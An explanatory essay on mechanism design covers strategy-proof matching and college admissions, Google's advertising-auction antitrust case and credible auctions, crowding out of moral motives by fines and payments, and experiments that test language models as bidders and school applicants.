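Hungary's national college admissions show the same behaviour on a larger scale. Applicants can list a course with a tuition waiver, without one, or both ways, and adding the version with a waiver costs nothing. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* that 11% of applicants passed up this chance of a waiver.

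### Costly mistakes or harmless omissions

Most of these choices made no difference to the result. Of 130 Israeli applicants who misreported, between 3 and 10 lost funding because of it. In Hungary, between 12.3% and 18.7% of the choices affected the result, and those cost an average of $6,600. The average loss across everyone who made such a choice was roughly $800 to $1,200, and they had nothing to gain by it.

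People seem to leave out options they think they have no chance of getting. In 2012 the Hungarian government cut the number of tuition waivers in business, law and the social sciences by about 80%. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2017), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, estimated that this raised the rate of such omissions among school leavers by 19 percentage points, from a base of 6%. An applicant who is certain to be refused a waiver loses nothing by not asking for one.

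But applicants often cannot be certain, and they lose nothing by asking. The medical students with high assigned test scores misreported less often than the others but lost more money when they did. The counts for Israel and Hungary also miss every applicant who left a favourite programme off the list, since nobody else knows which programme that was.

The most likely cause of this is misunderstanding. Many applicants appear to think, as Boston's parents correctly did, that an ambitious first choice puts their other choices at risk. Distrust explains little, at least among the medical students, 97% of whom trusted the organisers to run the algorithm honestly. A wish to avoid disappointment does not seem to explain it either. Rees-Jones and Skowronek reminded half the students where they expected to match before they wrote their lists, and the reminder made no difference.

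Even harmless omissions can mislead officials who use the lists to judge demand, because selective courses will look less popular than they are. Omissions that hurt the applicant also change who gets a place, which can benefit poorer applicants. Better-off Hungarian applicants were more likely to forgo waivers, other things equal, so some waivers went to poorer applicants instead. In the medical experiment, women were eight percentage points more likely to misreport than men. A strategy-proof rule therefore reduces the advantage of understanding how the system works but does not eliminate it.

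### When honesty is obviously best

Shengwu Li proposed in 2017 that some strategy-proof rules are easier to understand than others. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant could first deviate from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

Vickrey's sealed-bid auction fails this test. Suppose the object is worth $50 to a bidder. At worst, she gains nothing by bidding $50, because she loses, while at best she gains $45 by bidding $60, because she wins when the next bid is only $5. To see that overbidding doesn't help, she has to notice that an honest bid would also have won at $5, and then check every other case the same way.

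A rising-clock auction gives the same result in a simpler form. The price rises in steps, bidders drop out when they like, and the last one left pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. At $30, the bidder who values the object at $50 gains nothing by leaving and might gain by staying, with no risk of a loss if they drop out at $50. Once the price reaches $50, staying can't bring a gain and might bring a loss. At each price, the bidder can see the right choice without considering what the others will do.

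Li found that laboratory participants stayed closer to the honest strategy with the clock than with sealed bids. In another of Li's experiments, four people divided four cash prizes in order of a random priority score. In one version, each handed in a ranking of the prizes beforehand, as the tax inspectors in Punjab did with their postings. The best strategy was to list the prizes from largest to smallest, but Hassidim and colleagues report that 29% of rankings did not, and that 36% of rounds ended differently than they would have with honest rankings. People with the lowest priority were about three times as likely to misreport as those with the highest. Because the scores were random, this difference shows that poor prospects themselves lead people to misreport. Mistakes were much rarer when people took turns picking a prize.

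Schools usually cannot let pupils take turns choosing. If every school ranked pupils by the same exam, the top scorer could choose first, then the next, and everyone would see that honesty was best. But if Ana ranks first at Hill and Ben ranks first at Lake, no single order of choosing fits both schools. Whether Ana can have Lake depends on what Ben and Cal want, and she has to answer without knowing that. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) proved in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof* that, in general, no procedure that always produces a stable match can be obviously strategy-proof for either side, however it arranges its questions.

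Ashlagi and Gonczarowski found an obviously strategy-proof procedure for cases where the schools' priorities are similar enough. It asks pupils one at a time whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. In *Engineering Simplicity*, a study of language models, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) say they know of no earlier experiment with such a procedure, so nobody seems to have shown that it helps people.

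### Explaining the rules

Where the rules have to stay complicated, organisers can try to explain them better. After allowing for other differences between students, Rees-Jones and Skowronek found that medical students who had taken advice from the match's official website were about 10 percentage points more likely to rank honestly. Advice from fellow students made no clear difference. Students who look up the official advice may be more careful in general, so the advice itself may explain only part of the gap.

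In *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024) compared several explanations in a laboratory. Many participants learned the steps of deferred acceptance well enough to work out the results themselves, but still did not see that ranking honestly was safe. An explanation based on the menu conveyed that safety significantly better than the others. The average effect on behaviour was small, but participants whose understanding passed a certain level ranked honestly at very high rates.

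Some of those participants may have been quicker to understand things in general. Even so, the result is a good reason for school districts to spend less time explaining the rounds of applications and rejections, and more time telling parents that their list cannot change which schools would take their child, only which of those schools the child gets.

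## Google's advertising auctions: when the party running the mechanism can cheat

Strategy-proof rules protect participants from one another but not from whoever runs the mechanism. In a sealed second-price auction with bids of $10 and $4, a seller who alone sees the bids can invent a rival bid of $9 and charge the winner $9 instead of $4. Bidders who expect this will stop bidding their true values, because a bid of $10 lets the seller charge just under $10.

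For about a decade, Google ran second-price auctions for advertising space on other companies' websites while also working for the sellers and many of the bidders. In April 2025 a federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised two parts of this business. In other lawsuits, plaintiffs accuse Google of secretly altering bids, fees and minimum prices.

### How a website sells an advert

When someone opens a news page, the publisher's software offers the ad space for sale and fills it before the page finishes loading. Google has a product at each step of the sale.

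| Product | Works for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ads (formerly AdWords) | Advertisers, many of them small | Bids on their behalf |
| DV360 | Large advertisers | Bids on their behalf |
| AdX | Both sides | Runs the auction and keeps a fee, usually about 20% |
| DFP | Publishers | Compares offers and chooses the advert |

Google already had a huge number of advertisers from its search business when it bought DoubleClick, the company behind DFP, in 2008. Combining the businesses was convenient for customers, since a small shop could advertise on thousands of sites through one account. But a publisher wants a high price, an advertiser wants a low one, and the exchange's owner wants the sale to go through its exchange rather than a rival's. In 2016 a Google manager compared the arrangement to a big bank owning the New York Stock Exchange.

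### What the court found

The Department of Justice and 17 states brought the case in Virginia. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' ad servers, such as DFP, and for ad exchanges, such as AdX. She also ruled that Google had unlawfully tied the two together, because publishers needed AdX to reach many of Google's advertisers and needed DFP to get real-time bids from AdX. She rejected a claim about a third market, for advertisers' tools, and did not find the purchase of DoubleClick illegal in itself.

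*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) lists some of the policies that strengthened Google's monopoly. "First Look" let AdX buy space before other exchanges could compete for it. "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for Google than for its rivals.

"Last Look" gave AdX a different advantage. Suppose the best offer for a space from rival exchanges was $6. DFP passed that figure to AdX as the price to beat, and a bidder on AdX could take the space for a cent more. The rival might have been willing to pay $8, but it had to bid without seeing anyone else's offer and had no chance to raise its bid.

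### What the states say about Bernanke

Texas and other states sued Google separately in 2020, and their filings describe a secret programme called Bernanke. According to AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed On Project Bernanke And Jedi Blue*, Google charged advertisers based on one bid but paid publishers based on a lower one. It kept the difference or used it to raise its customers' bids in later auctions.

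A simplified example that ignores fees shows how this could work. In the first auction, two of Google's advertisers bid $10 and $8, and a competing buying tool bids $5. Google withholds the $8 bid from the exchange, so the publisher receives only $5. Google still charges the winner $8 and keeps the $3 difference. In the second auction, Google's advertiser bids $10 and the competing tool bids $12. Google uses $2 of the $3 it kept to outbid the competing tool.

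| | Honest second-price auctions | With Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| First auction: winner pays | $8 | $8 |
| First auction: publisher receives | $8 | $5 |
| Second auction: winner | The $12 bidder, paying $10 | The $10 bidder, with $2 from Google |
| Second auction: publisher receives | $10 | $12 |
| Left with Google | $0 | $1 |

According to MediaPost, the Texas complaint gives a similar example, in which a $10 bid beats a $12 bid, and presents it as a loss to the publisher. In the simplified version, the publisher gains on that auction but loses $1 over the two auctions combined. The harm to the competing tool is clearer, because it loses a sale that its customer valued more.

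Neither side could have noticed, because the first winner pays exactly what an honest auction would have charged and the publisher sees a believable second bid of $5. Withholding the second-highest bid is a known practice of bidding rings, which are groups of buyers who agree not to compete. Here the advertisers did not know they were in a ring, and its organiser kept the savings.

Texas said that Bernanke earned Google $230 million in 2013. Google acknowledged in court that it did not disclose the details to publishers. But it denied having an unfair advantage and said the data it used was comparable to what other buying tools hold, according to ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*. The Virginia ruling was based on the tie and the policies around it, so it does not settle this dispute.

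Mi3's *Three ways 17 US states say Google fleeced billions* describes two more programmes in the states' suit. Google called the suit "full of inaccuracies". One of the programmes, Dynamic Revenue Share, varied the exchange's fee from one sale to the next. If the top bid on AdX was $10 and the publisher had another offer of $9, a 20% fee would leave the publisher $8 and AdX would lose the sale. A 10% fee would win it, and Google could recover the money by taking more than 20% on other sales.

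The other programme, Reserve Price Optimisation, raised the minimum price for particular advertisers based on their past bids. An advertiser who kept bidding $10 and paying $4 might then face a minimum of $9. This raises the price as the invented rival did, but without a false statement about any single auction. It also discourages honest bidding, because bidding the full value of an ad today can raise the advertiser's price later, much as a good year at a Wells Fargo branch raised the next year's sales goal.

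### Three properties, of which an auction can have two

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) asked which auctions are credible, meaning that even a selfish operator would run them honestly. In their model, the operator talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules in any way that no single bidder would detect.

They considered sales of one object in which only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent draws from the same known distribution. No auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue in this setting is at once static (every bidder submits one sealed bid), strategy-proof and credible. Each of the three familiar formats has two of these properties.

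| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sealed first-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose two bidders each have a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10. A seller who wants the most revenue should announce a reserve, or minimum price, of $5. (With a single buyer, a price of $p$ sells with probability $(10-p)/10$, so expected revenue is $p(10-p)/10$, which is greatest at $p=5$.) If the true values are $10 and $4, the winner of an honest second-price auction pays the reserve of $5. A seller who has seen the sealed bid of $10 can invent a rival bid of $9 and gain $4 without any risk.

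In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder is left, which also makes honesty easier to understand than with sealed bids. At $5 the seller sees that one bidder remains and could pretend that there are two. But the seller knows only that the remaining bidder's value is at least $5. Pushing the price to $p$ earns

$$p \cdot \frac{10-p}{5}$$

on average, which is $4.80 at a price of $6 and $4.20 at $7. Stopping honestly earns a certain $5. The reserve is essential here. Without it, the auction should end at $4, and pushing on to $5 would earn about $4.17 on average. An honest reserve has already captured that gain.

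In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the seller cannot change the price by inventing a rival. The seller can only sell to the highest bidder or accept less. Bidding is harder, though, because bidders who bid their full value make no profit. In equilibrium, the bidder with a value of $10 bids $6.25, and working that out takes some knowledge of how the other bidder's value is distributed. On average, the seller earns as much as under honest second-price rules, where the same bidder would pay $5 half the time and an average of $7.50 otherwise, which also comes to $6.25.

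The descending auction, in which the price falls until somebody accepts, resists fake bids even better. *Credible Auctions* considers an operator who can lie in many ways, while *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) studies sellers who enter bids under false names. Among revenue-maximising formats, only the descending auction gives such a seller nothing to gain even if the seller knows every bidder's value, because a fake acceptance ends the sale.

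### The switch to first-price auctions

Google moved AdX to first-price auctions in 2019, after most of its competitors had already switched. The trilemma helps explain this shift. As Acquisition Talk's *An auction trilemma* (2019) points out, some online advertising auctions last only milliseconds, which leaves no time for several rounds. Such auctions can be strategy-proof or credible, but not both, and advertisers had become suspicious of exchanges.

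The switch to first-price auctions also had a more mundane reason. Publishers had begun to offer the same space on several exchanges at once, and comparing the exchanges' second prices could give the space to a lower bidder. Suppose one exchange has bids of $10 and $4 and submits $4, while another has bids of $6 and $5 and submits $5. The second exchange wins, although the highest bidder was on the first. If each exchange submits its highest bid instead, the $10 bidder wins. It is hard to tell how much of the switch was due to this problem and how much to distrust.

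First-price rules also protect publishers less than the theorem might imply. Akbarpour and Li assume that the operator wants the highest price, but an exchange that also works for buyers may prefer a lower one. If the exchange shows its own customers the best competing bid, they can win by bidding a cent more, as they could under Last Look. Google ended Last Look when it switched to first-price auctions, but it continued to operate on both sides of the market.

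### An operator with its own interests

Most of mechanism design assumes that the operator follows the rules, and corruption and capture violate that assumption. A property tax inspector in Punjab also runs a mechanism, and can undercharge one owner without the others noticing because each owner sees only their own bill. A captured regulator likewise departs from rules that look sound as written.

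Rules that encourage participants to bid honestly can increase the operator's temptation to cheat. A dishonest seller can learn exactly how much a bidder was willing to pay from an honest bid, but not from one shaded below that amount. A designer who expects the operator to cheat may therefore do better with a rule that is harder for participants, such as a first-price auction, than with one that is safe only if the operator is honest.

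### What the court ordered in 2026

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell AdX and, if necessary, DFP later. On 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused to order either sale or to make Google publish the code for DFP's final auction, according to *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026). TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that the judge called a sale "neither realistic nor needed".

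Google must instead change its conduct. DFP must work as well with other exchanges as with AdX, and AdX must send real-time bids to competing ad servers. Google Ads must not favour AdX. The Department of Justice (2026) says Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, rather than the fifteen the plaintiffs requested. Montoya, who criticises the ruling, notes that the judge left DV360 out of the data-sharing rules and rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation.

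The main dispute was over whether rules about conduct would be enough. The plaintiffs argued that Google would find new ways to favour itself as long as it owned every stage, and they had evidence that it had previously replaced one unpopular policy with another. Google replied in its post-trial brief that the plaintiffs' own lead economist had agreed that a sale would be unnecessary if conduct remedies were well designed and enforced. That is a fair point, but enforcement requires someone who can detect violations. Google also wrote in the brief that the plaintiffs' technical expert had admitted that Google's engineers understand the products better, which is a disadvantage similar to the one Boeing's regulators had.

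European regulators disagree with the American court. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in 2025 and has said that only selling part of the business would end the conflict of interest. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) compares the two positions.

Google was appealing by late October 2026. The Justice Department had said in September that it was considering its options. Google also asked a New York court to pause a trial of private claims. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a certified class of publishers opposed the delay, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

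### Making the operator's promise believable

Publishing every bid after each auction would let the $4 bidder see that somebody supposedly bid $9. But the seller could invent the bidder as well as the bid, so the record would need verified identities. Public bids would also expose advertisers' strategies and make collusion easier, since each member of a ring could check that the others had kept their bids low.

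Cryptography can hide the bids until it is too late for the auctioneer to add a fake one. In a deferred revelation auction, each bidder first sends a deposit and a commitment, which is a scrambled version of their bid that they cannot change later. Everyone receives all the commitments before anyone reveals a bid. Anyone who then refuses to reveal their bid loses the deposit, and the winner pays the second-highest bid.

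The seller can still submit a fake commitment at $9, but must do so before knowing the real bids. If the highest real bid is $8, the seller must either reveal the fake and lose the sale or hide it and lose the deposit. With a large enough deposit, the fake bid works like a higher reserve, so it doesn't raise the seller's expected profit, because the announced reserve was already the most profitable one.

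This method needs a second round and a way to ensure everyone sees the same commitments. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), researchers first used a blockchain for this and later showed that any public broadcast channel would work. The guarantee holds only for certain distributions of values and fails for some sales of several items. The method also would not have stopped Bernanke if Google's own buying tool had made the commitments, because the tool could have altered the bids first. Advertisers would have to make the commitments themselves, which would be hard for a small shop bidding a fraction of a cent.

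Separate ownership removes an exchange's reason to favour one company's buying tool or ad server. Separation is expensive and slow, though, and Brinkema doubted that a buyer for AdX would appear. A separate exchange that keeps a percentage of each sale would still gain from inventing a rival bid in a second-price auction, so separation works best with a credible auction format.

An outside audit is cheaper and could expose some of what the states allege. An auditor who compared what the advertiser paid with what the publisher received, after the announced fees, would have found the missing $3 in the first Bernanke auction. The auditor could check a random sample instead of billions of sales. If an exchange alters 1% of its auctions, a sample of 500 will include at least one altered auction more than 99% of the time. The auditor should collect the records directly from advertisers and publishers,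 because a dishonest exchange could supply false figures that match each other.

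## Day-care fines in Haifa: when a payment changes what people think they owe

When day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. Most mechanism design takes people's motives as fixed, but if the rules change what participants want, even an honest operator can get a bad result.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centres in one part of the city for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and their contracts did not say what happened if a parent was late. A teacher waited with the child. After four weeks of counting late pick-ups, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. They added the fine to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the money went to the owner, not to the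 teacher who had waited. A babysitter at the time earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

If every child attended every day, late pick-ups in the fined centres rose from about 5% of the total to about 10%.

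### A price for lateness, or news about the penalty

The paper's title gives the best-known explanation. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse. The fine made it look like a service on sale for 10 shekels, and a parent who pays for a service has no reason to feel guilty about using it.

Another explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected a centre to do about lateness. Before the fine, they did not know how it would react to frequent lateness, and some may have feared that it would exclude their child. Suppose a parent thinks each late pick-up carries a 1 in 500 chance of losing the child's place, and that this would be as bad as losing 10,000 shekels. Being late then costs 20 shekels on average. When the centre announces a fine of 10 shekels, the parent concludes that nothing worse will happen. The expected cost of lateness has halved, so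 even a completely selfish parent who never felt guilty about being late will come late more often.

Gneezy and Rustichini thought their data could not decide between these explanations. The second more simply explains what happened after the fine ended, because parents would not forget that the centre was lenient. If the fine had turned a favour into a purchase, cancelling it might have turned the purchase back into a favour. To explain why this did not happen, the researchers had to add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity".

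A centre could test the two explanations by promising never to punish lateness, while reminding parents that a teacher can't go home until they arrive. Lateness should rise, even without a fine, if fear of punishment had kept parents punctual, but change little if guilt had kept them punctual.

### Doubts about the study

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, even with a sample of only ten centres. Late pick-ups rose more in each of the six fined centres than in any of the other four. There are 210 ways to choose six centres from ten, so if the fine had made no difference, a random draw would produce this pattern only once in 210 times. This calculation leaves out two other centres, which the researchers had dropped because their records were incomplete. It is less certain that the result would hold in other places or with other fines.

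Nick Brown, quoted in Andrew Gelman's blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), found it hard to believe that the study took place exactly as described. He noted that the number of children in each centre never seems to change, though one reader replied that this might be the number enrolled. Brown also said that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had asked to contact the centres, but that the researchers had lost the list of names. Gelman had not examined the study in detail.

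Gneezy and Rustichini responded to Rubinstein's concerns with another experiment, reported in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). They again fined parents at six of ten centres, but this time they recorded each family's lateness, and the managers agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Lateness rose again, mostly among families who had often been late before, and rose further when the fine ended. This strengthens the original finding, although the same researchers ran both experiments and described the second only in a short draft.

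Readers of Gelman's post also pointed to an online survey in which people said they would be late less often if they were fined. This is weak evidence, since people may not know how they would react to a real fine.

A French town provides better evidence that fines can work. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had designed the fine with a group that included parents, and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases.

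The study compares one year with the next and has no control group, so something else may have contributed to the fall. Its findings also fit both explanations of the Haifa result. The town's message may have preserved parents' sense of obligation, and the threat of exclusion meant they could not assume that a fine was the worst penalty.

### Adding a payment to a moral motive

Economists usually assume that a payment adds to a person's other motives without changing them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this assumption separability. When a payment weakens a moral motive, economists say it crowds the motive out.

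Suppose a volunteer at a food bank works $a$ hours a month. Each hour brings a payment $s$ and moral satisfaction worth $m$, while the effort costs $a^2/2$, so that each further hour is harder than the last. Under separability, the volunteer's utility is

$$u = sa + ma - \frac{a^2}{2},$$

which is greatest at $a = s + m$. Each extra dollar of pay brings one more hour.

Now suppose that receiving any payment at all lowers the moral satisfaction by $c$ per hour. For any $s$ above zero, utility becomes

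$$u = sa + (m - c)a - \frac{a^2}{2},$$

and the volunteer works $s + m - c$ hours. A payment smaller than $c$ therefore reduces the work done. With $m = 10$ and $c = 6$, the results are as follows.

| Payment per hour | Hours under separability | Hours with crowding out | Total pay with crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 10 | $0 |
| $3 | 13 | 7 | $21 |
| $6 | 16 | 10 | $60 |
| $10 | 20 | 14 | $140 |

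The food bank should not start paying just because the rate would exceed $6 an hour. At $10 an hour, it spends $140 to gain four hours, or $35 per extra hour, because it also pays for ten hours it used to get free. Under separability, each extra hour would cost $20 at the same rate.

Crowding out can also grow with the payment. If each dollar removes 50 cents of moral satisfaction, the payment still increases the motivation to work, but by half as much. If each dollar removes $1.50, the volunteer works less as the payment rises, until the moral motive is gone at about $6.67 an hour. Above that, the volunteer works only for money and needs $10 an hour to work as much as before the payment was introduced.

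Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated both kinds of crowding out from an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, in which 192 German students contributed to a common fund. With no bonus, the students gave an average of 37 units, 12 more than selfish students would have given. A small bonus for the largest contributor made no significant difference. A large bonus raised the average to 53, but that was only 3 more than selfish students would have given with the same bonus.

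At Wells Fargo, rewards for selling drew effort away from care, whereas here the payment weakens people's reason for doing what it is meant to encourage.

### What the offer of a payment reveals

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) explains how a reward can discourage people by revealing what the person offering it knows. A parent who offers a child money to read a book may suggest that the book is dull, or that the child is a poor reader.

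Suppose a worker expects a task to bring satisfaction worth 12 and take effort worth 10, and so would do it without pay. The manager, who knows the task better, offers a bonus of 3. The worker guesses that managers offer bonuses only for unpleasant tasks, and raises the estimate of the effort to 14. The worker still accepts, since 12 + 3 is more than 14, but will refuse next time if there is no bonus. If the offer had raised the estimate to 16, the worker would have refused at once, since 12 + 3 is less than 16.

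People can also draw conclusions from a penalty. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that the number of firefighters calling in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold, and that sick days later rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year. The firefighters may have resented the distrust behind the new rule, or taken the 15 days to be an allowance they were entitled to use. There was no comparison group, so other causes are possible.

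This model assumes that the principal knows something the agent does not. It suits parents, teachers and managers better than blood banks, because people can judge for themselves whether giving blood is worthwhile. Bénabou and Tirole therefore explained charitable acts differently in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). People give partly to look generous, and a reward makes observers wonder whether they gave for the money.

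In a simple version of the model, people differ in how much they care about the cause and how much they want money, and the two are unrelated. Observers see only how much each person contributes. If the reward per unit is $y$, the average contribution is

$$A + By + \frac{M}{1 + h^2y^2},$$

where $A$ is the average concern for the cause, $B$ the average desire for money and $M$ the strength of the wish to look generous. The number $h$ measures how much people differ in their desire for money compared with their concern for the cause. The last term shrinks as the reward grows, because observers give generosity less of the credit. One of the paper's numerical examples has $A = 4$, $B = 3$, $M = 44$ and $h = 0.2$.

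| Reward | Concern for the cause and desire for money | Wish to look generous | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 7 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 19 | 22.0 | 41.0 |
| 7 | 25 | 14.9 | 39.9 |
| 14 | 46 | 5.0 | 51.0 |

A tiny reward raises contributions slightly, because it hardly affects what observers think. Rewards from about 2 to 12 leave contributions lower than no reward would, and larger ones raise them because the money outweighs the lost reputation. If people cared less about looking generous, with $M$ below about 23, a larger reward would always bring larger contributions. A reward can lower contributions even in private, because people also judge their own character by what they have done.

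### Paying people to give blood

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. He persuaded few economists at the time, partly because he had little hard evidence. In 1973 William Upton found that a cash reward brought in new donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for nothing. Crowding out would explain both results, because a payment can displace a moral motive only in people who already have one.

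Mellström and Johannesson (2005), in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, tested the claim on 238 people in Sweden. They asked one group to become blood donors without pay and offered a second group 50 kronor (about $7) to do the same. A third group could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

| Share willing to become donors | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or a gift to charity |
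|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men | 28% | 37% | 33% |

The payment reduced the share of women who were willing by almost half, and the charity option reversed the fall. The differences among men were not statistically significant, and neither was the fall from 43% to 33% for both sexes together. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 40 people, so the result for women needs repeating.

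Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women may care more about appearing compassionate, and a gift to charity would restore that appearance. But the simpler model fits almost as well, because more women than men were willing to donate unpaid, so women may have had more moral motivation to lose.

Larger studies in the United States found that rewards increased blood donations. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim examined thousands of American Red Cross blood drives in *Will There Be Blood?* (2012). Drives that offered gifts attracted more donors, and more valuable gifts had a larger effect, though some of these donors would otherwise have gone to a drive nearby. The same researchers offered gift cards in a field experiment, reported in *Rewarding Volunteers* (2014), and donations again rose with the value of the reward.

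These findings are strong evidence that rewards don't usually reduce the supply of blood. They don't directly contradict the Swedish result, because a gift may look more like thanks than cash does. A blood bank considering rewards should expect them to work, but check how many of the extra donations it would have received anyway at another place or time.

### How common crowding out is

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 economic experiments that could test separability, with more than 26,000 participants in 36 countries. Crowding out was common, but in nearly a third of the experiments incentives strengthened moral motives instead. In one of these, Juan Camilo Cárdenas asked Colombian villagers to share an imaginary natural resource. Without a fine, they took 44% less than selfish people would have. When he introduced a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than selfish people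 facing the same fine would have, possibly because the fine reminded them of what they owed each other.

The survey cannot show how often crowding out happens in ordinary economic life, because the experiments put people in situations where moral motives matter. Safelite's windscreen installers worked faster when paid by the windscreen, and former convicts in Italy committed fewer crimes when they faced longer sentences for reoffending. The tax collectors in Punjab also responded to bonuses much as standard theory predicts, including by charging larger bribes.

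It is also unclear how long crowding out lasts. People may behave differently only while a payment is on offer, just as they behave differently in a shop than at a family dinner. But incentives may also affect which values people learn, much as training can alter an AI system's motives. Experiments that last a few weeks provide little evidence about such long-term effects.

### What a designer can do

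A designer who suspects crowding out should try the payment on a small group, with a comparison group, and then withdraw it from some of the people who received it to see whether any damage persists. Cancelling the fine did not restore punctuality at the Haifa centres, and a city that had introduced it everywhere would have had the same problem on a larger scale.

The trial should include more than one amount. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, people answered 50 questions from an intelligence test for a fixed fee. Some also received 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those offered 0.1 shekels scored lowest, below even those offered nothing extra. A designer who tried only the smallest payment might have wrongly concluded that paying for answers never works.

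How a designer presents a payment can matter as much as its size. Asnières-sur-Seine told parents whom they were inconveniencing, and the Swedish researchers let donors give the money away. Both approaches are cheap to try. A fine can also come with a warning that repeated lateness will have more serious consequences, so that parents don't mistake the fine for permission to be late.

Often the best choice is to pay nothing. In Asnières-sur-Seine, only about 0.6% of pick-ups were late before the fine, so a reward for punctuality would have gone almost entirely to parents who were already on time. A fine avoids this cost because punctual parents never pay it, but it can still weaken the sense of obligation that keeps most of them punctual.

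## Language models as bidders, applicants and price setters

Language models that act for people sometimes misreport even where honesty is the best strategy, as many medical students and college applicants do. Novikov writes that AI systems began participating in mechanisms in 2023, and researchers have since tested models in auctions, school matching, negotiation and pricing. Pricing raises a different concern, which is that a model can serve its owner well at customers' expense.

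### Sealed bids, clocks and school rankings

Zhu and colleagues tested four older, fairly weak models because these still made enough mistakes to study. In the auctions, three bidders each received a random value between $0 and $49. They either submitted sealed bids under second-price rules or watched a clock raise the price in steps of 50 cents and said at each step whether they would stay in. In the matching test, four students applied to four schools. They either ranked all four schools under deferred acceptance or answered a series of questions, such as whether a given school was their favourite among those left. The clock and the questions are obviously strategy-proof, which should make the honest choice easier to recognise.

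| Model | Bid minus value, sealed bids | Bid minus value, clock | Pairs of schools ranked in the wrong order | Wrong answers to step-by-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% | 1.4% |

With sealed bids, all four models bid too low on average, whereas people in laboratory auctions tend to bid too high. Claude's average error was small because its high and low bids partly cancelled out, but its typical bid was off by about $2. The clock reduced the average error for every model, though not by much for Gemini. It did not show bidders when others had dropped out, so the improvement probably came from the simpler choice rather than from extra information.

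The matching results are harder to interpret because a wrongly ordered pair and a wrong answer are different kinds of error, so comparing the percentages does not show whether the questions helped. Claude made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions, and in 13 of those mistakes it turned down the school it was supposed to like best.

### Prompts that helped and prompts that hurt

Changing the form of an auction or a school match can be difficult, so Zhu and colleagues also tried adding a few sentences to the instructions. The most successful addition, which told students that under deferred acceptance "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", cut ranking errors from 4.2% to 0.2%. The equivalent advice for sealed bids was that a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays.

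| Added instructions | Average sealed bid minus value | Ranking errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| Why honesty is safe | −$1.53 | 0.2% |
| An outline of the possible outcomes | −$1.13 | 1.7% |
| Think one rejection ahead | Not tested | 7.8% |
| Think two rejections ahead | Not tested | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others will do | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others expect you to do | −$3.47 | 9.1% |

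Prompting the models to think more strategically generally made them perform worse. Gemma's ranking errors rose from 2.6% to 14.3% when the prompt asked what other students expected it to do. The honest strategy does not depend on the other participants, so a prompt about them cannot help and may cause errors if the model has not identified that strategy. The same prompts might help in a first-price auction, where a good bid depends on what others will bid.

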